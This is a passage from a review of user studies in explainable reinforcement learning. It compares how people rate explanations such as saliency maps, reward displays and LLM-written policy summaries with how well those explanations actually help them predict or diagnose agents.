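Two of the three experiments tested saliency maps, and neither found a significant benefit. The 2021 experiment showed maps from layer-wise relevance propagation over video, while the 2025 experiment showed a still image made with SARFA, which marks whatever most influences the next action. The lack of a significant benefit therefore isn't limited to one method or to video, though both studies used the same game.

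The 2023 paper compares counterfactual states with saliency maps only indirectly. It reports that people reached 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps in the 2021 experiment and 50% with the new counterfactual states, although the latter score, 1.65 out of 3, is 55%. It also cites an experiment by Septon and colleagues in which people reached 60% with reward decomposition. These percentages can't show which explanation is best, because the marking rules differed. In 2021 a wrong object could lose someone a point, whereas in 2023 it could only prevent them from earning one.

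Saliency maps did seem to help people in the Breakout experiment, where the question was what the agent was looking at. A goal is harder to infer from a saliency map, because a bright patch on a ghost is consistent with an agent that is fleeing the ghost, hunting it or trying to get caught. Huber and colleagues suggested in 2021 that it might be better to test saliency maps with agents that differ in something other than their rewards.

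## What participants say about explanations, compared with how they perform

In several of these experiments, researchers also asked participants to rate the explanations. Ratings are quick to collect, but Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it serves its purpose. When researchers collected both, ratings and test scores sometimes agreed, but people also gave high ratings to explanations that apparently hadn't helped them.

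### Sixty satisfied participants

The clearest case is the Space Invaders experiment, in which all 60 participants called the explanations useful. Among the 30 who saw nearest-neighbour examples, the number who picked the right agent fell from 19 to 14. In the other group, 27 of 30 picked the right agent. Since both groups gave the same answer about usefulness, their approval can't be good evidence that explanations help people find the flawed agent, although Olson and colleagues cite it as further evidence of this.

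Only one of the 60 participants called the videos of the agents useful, although the nearest-neighbour group had made more correct choices from the videos alone.

People in that group often wrote that the examples confused them. One was "not sure how it related to the decision to move or shoot." They may still have been sincere in calling the explanations useful, because an explanation can help someone drop a wrong belief without leading them to the right one. Another participant had suspected that the flawed agent couldn't see the barriers, when in fact it couldn't see its ship, and gave up this idea after looking at the chart of their own answers.

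### Satisfaction and trust

The StarCraft II experiment with causal diagrams and the coffee experiment both used questionnaires by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, in which people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about their satisfaction and trust.

In the StarCraft II experiment, people who saw the abstract causal explanations had the highest prediction scores. They also gave higher ratings:

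| What people rated | Lead over relevant-variable explanations | Lead over no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.87 (p = 0.012) | 0.71 (p = 0.061) |
| Sufficient detail | 1.01 (p = 0.002) | 0.75 (p = 0.039) |
| Satisfaction | 0.74 (p = 0.029) | 0.63 (p = 0.082) |
| Understanding | 0.40 (p = 0.316) | 0.33 (p = 0.497) |

The rating in the last row is the closest to what the prediction test measured, and it's the only one without a significant difference. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. But this rating alone would not have been good evidence that the causal explanations improved understanding.

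The leads in the middle column are all larger than those on the right, so participants must have rated relevant-variable explanations slightly lower than no explanation. The group that received these explanations did slightly better on the prediction test than the group that received none. Both gaps are small, but the ratings may be lower because a poor explanation gives people something to criticise that a video alone doesn't.

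The researchers also asked whether people felt confident in the agent and found it predictable, reliable and safe. None of these ratings differed significantly between groups, so people who could predict the agent better didn't rate it as significantly more predictable. The researchers suggest that trust takes longer to develop, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. If the agent isn't trustworthy, a good explanation shouldn't have raised trust in it.

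Ratings and performance agree much better in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. People who saw what the coffee-making robot had expected were much better at finding the cause of its failures than people who didn't. They were also more satisfied (p = 0.004), reported more trust (p = 0.034) and found the task less demanding (p = 0.0001). The trust result is the weakest, and if that test was one-sided, like the tests of accuracy, a two-sided p-value would be about 0.07.

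It's also unclear whether more trust was a good thing here, since the robot failed in all four videos. The researchers describe the result as trust in the agent, but the one questionnaire statement they quote is about being wary of "the tool". Higher trust makes sense if people were rating the error reports, since the reports with pictures were more informative, but less sense if they were rating the robot, which had given them little reason to trust it.

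These are comparisons between groups. They don't show whether the most satisfied individuals were also the best at finding the causes.

### Confidence in wrong answers

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* allows a closer comparison, because people rated their confidence each time they named a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal. After using each kind of explanation, they also rated from 1 to 5 how easy it had made the task and how well it had helped them understand the goal.

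| Explanation | Correct overall | Ease | Understanding | "Confident" or "very confident" answers | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 | 271 of 400 | 57% |
| Expected future rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 | 180 of 400 | 37% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 | 220 of 400 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 | 188 of 400 | 24% |

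Across all four explanations, people were confident or very confident in 859 answers, and 62% of those were wrong. Towers and colleagues conclude that people were generally overconfident. It's hard to say by how much, because "confident" doesn't correspond to a particular percentage. But people were clearly overconfident with saliency maps, since they felt confident in nearly half of their answers and did no better on those than random guessing.

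Future studies could measure overconfidence directly by asking participants how sure they are of each answer, as a percentage. Overconfidence is then the average stated probability minus the percentage of correct answers. For example, if participants are 70% sure on average (an invented figure) and 24% of their answers are right, they are overconfident by 46 percentage points.

Confidence wasn't completely uninformative. Here is the share of correct answers at each level for two of the explanations, with the number of answers in brackets:

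| Confidence | Video | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 55.6% (9) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 28.6% (42) |
| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 28.7% (129) |
| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 29.7% (172) |
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 20.8% (48) |

For the videos, accuracy rises with confidence, except at the lowest confidence level, which has only five answers. A trend test gives p ≈ 0.03, assuming the answers are independent, but the correlation is weak, at about 0.11.

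Towers and colleagues report the opposite pattern for predictions of the next action, with accuracy falling at every step up in confidence. Their figures don't quite support this. Accuracy is practically the same at the three middle levels, so the decline depends on the lowest level, where 5 of 9 answers were right, and the highest, where 10 of 48 were. The same trend test gives p ≈ 0.19. It's safer to conclude that confidence did not predict accuracy with this explanation than that confident people did worse.

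Ratings of ease and understanding were also a poor guide to accuracy. People rated the next-action sentence almost as highly as the video for understanding, but were right about half as often with it. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and people may have rated how clear the sentence was, even though the question was about the agent's goal. The reward display received the lowest ratings for both ease and understanding but had the second-highest accuracy.

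Participants still gave the video the highest ratings, so a researcher who had only the ratings would have picked the best explanation. They also rated the other two explanations in the right order, if the reward display is left out.

Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between these ratings and people's accuracy. This may be partly because the measure of accuracy was so noisy. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, and with saliency maps the number they got right was probably mostly luck, which no rating could track. The lack of correlation is therefore weaker evidence against ratings than it seems, although noise doesn't explain why people were confident in wrong answers.

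### Preferring an explanation that doesn't fit the agent

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, people compared explanations of the search-and-rescue agents in pairs. They said which of the two was more helpful for understanding the agent's next action. The same 29 people also predicted actions in a separate task, so their preferences can be set beside their predictions:

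| Path compared with | Which one people preferred | Which one led to better predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Path (p < 0.001) | Path |
| State | No significant difference | Path |
| Human expert | Human expert (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |

Participants' preferences match how well they predicted in only one of the three rows. The State explanations are the most worrying case, because participants seem to have predicted worse with them than with no explanation, yet liked them about as much as the Path explanations.

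In interviews, some participants admitted that a State explanation didn't fit what the agent was doing, but still rated it as equal or better because it could be true of an agent with a different policy. The researchers think that people tend to accept explanations too readily. These participants seem to have judged whether the explanation was plausible in general, which doesn't help predict what this particular agent will do.

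False statements affected participants' preferences only when they compared Path with Template. This isn't surprising, since participants couldn't tell which statements were false.

The preference for the human expert is harder to interpret. The expert's text may just have been more pleasant to read, or it may have been slightly better in a way that a prediction test with 29 people was too small to detect.

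Two studies outside reinforcement learning tested the problem more directly with *placebic* explanations, which sound like explanations but give no useful reason. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), participants were about as satisfied with these as with *actionable* explanations, which give people something they can use, and saw no significant difference in explanatory power. The researchers count the similar satisfaction as support for their hypothesis, but finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal. The researchers also had trouble showing the expected differences between the groups that got explanations and the group that didn't.

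*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that satisfaction was only weakly correlated with high test scores, and that the tests were better than the ratings at identifying actionable explanations. Participants had to learn about Social Security, which they had little experience of, and the researchers think their findings apply most strongly to programs that teach people something new. People watching an unfamiliar agent are in a somewhat similar position, because they may not know enough to recognise an empty explanation.

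### A robot study that collected only ratings

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, asked people to rate explanations without giving them a task. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk saw pictures or videos of a robot before and after an action, such as moving from one room to another on its way to a table. They then read the robot's reason for the action and rated how useful that reason was from 0 to 10. The reason, chosen at random, was either a Q-value or a probability of success.

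The researchers collected 228 sets of answers and discarded those from people who had finished in under five minutes, which left 183. The average ratings depended heavily on how much people said they knew about machine learning:

| Participants | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 84 non-experts | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 experts | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The non-experts understandably much preferred explanations that gave a probability to ones that gave a Q-value. In one example, the robot's move to the right is explained either by saying that it "has a Q-value of 0.621" or by saying that it has an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. Someone who has never heard of Q-values can't tell whether 0.621 is good or bad.

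However, the two numbers may contain exactly the same information. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used estimates the probability directly from the Q-value:

estimated probability = ½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

R is the total reward for completing the task, and the program limits the result to between 0 and 1. If Q is 0.621 and R is 1, the formula gives 0.897. In that case, the second explanation is the first one converted to a more familiar scale.

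The ratings therefore can't show whether the probability is correct. If the robot reached the table only 60% of the time after this move, people would presumably have rated the explanation just as highly, because they had no way to check it. A familiar number that is wrong could also mislead people more than an unfamiliar one they ignore.

The non-experts also rated explanations slightly higher when the robot compared its action with an alternative. For explanations with probabilities, the average rating was 7.88 with a comparison and 7.25 without. But the robot made comparisons only in some situations, so the difference could be due to the situations.

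Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have been able to judge usefulness well, since they didn't perform the tasks themselves. The study is good evidence about which wording lay people like, but it gives no evidence about whether that wording would help them predict the robot's actions or find a fault in the robot.

### Why researchers should still collect ratings

Gyevnar and Towers recommend keeping ratings alongside objective tests. One reason is that people outside a laboratory can ignore an explanation they dislike. In an invented example, an explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, but only half the people given it read it, so average accuracy is 60%. An explanation that everybody reads would be better even if it raised accuracy only to 65%. Ratings give some idea of which explanations people would read, although people don't always use what they say they like.

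Ratings can also measure effort, which test scores and timings may miss. In the coffee experiment, both groups took about the same time, but the group with the extra pictures found the work easier. In the tank experiment, reward bars improved people's descriptions of the agent but made the task more mentally demanding. Performance and effort both matter when choosing a display that people have to use all day.

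Gyevnar and Towers warn that people with strong but incorrect beliefs about an agent can make worse mistakes than people who have seen no explanation. People who know they don't understand an agent might ask for help or watch it more closely, which people who are confidently wrong probably won't do. To find out which explanations produce confident mistakes, researchers have to collect confidence ratings and test scores from the same people.

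Researchers can measure trust better with a choice than with a questionnaire. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent's moves in a small grid game over five rounds. After each round, the program offered a replacement agent that agreed better with the corrections but could play worse. At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next round, and their bonus depended on the score. Researchers can mark this choice right or wrong, because it's a mistake to hand the game to an agent that plays worse than you do. They can't mark a trust rating unless they also establish how much trust the agent deserves.
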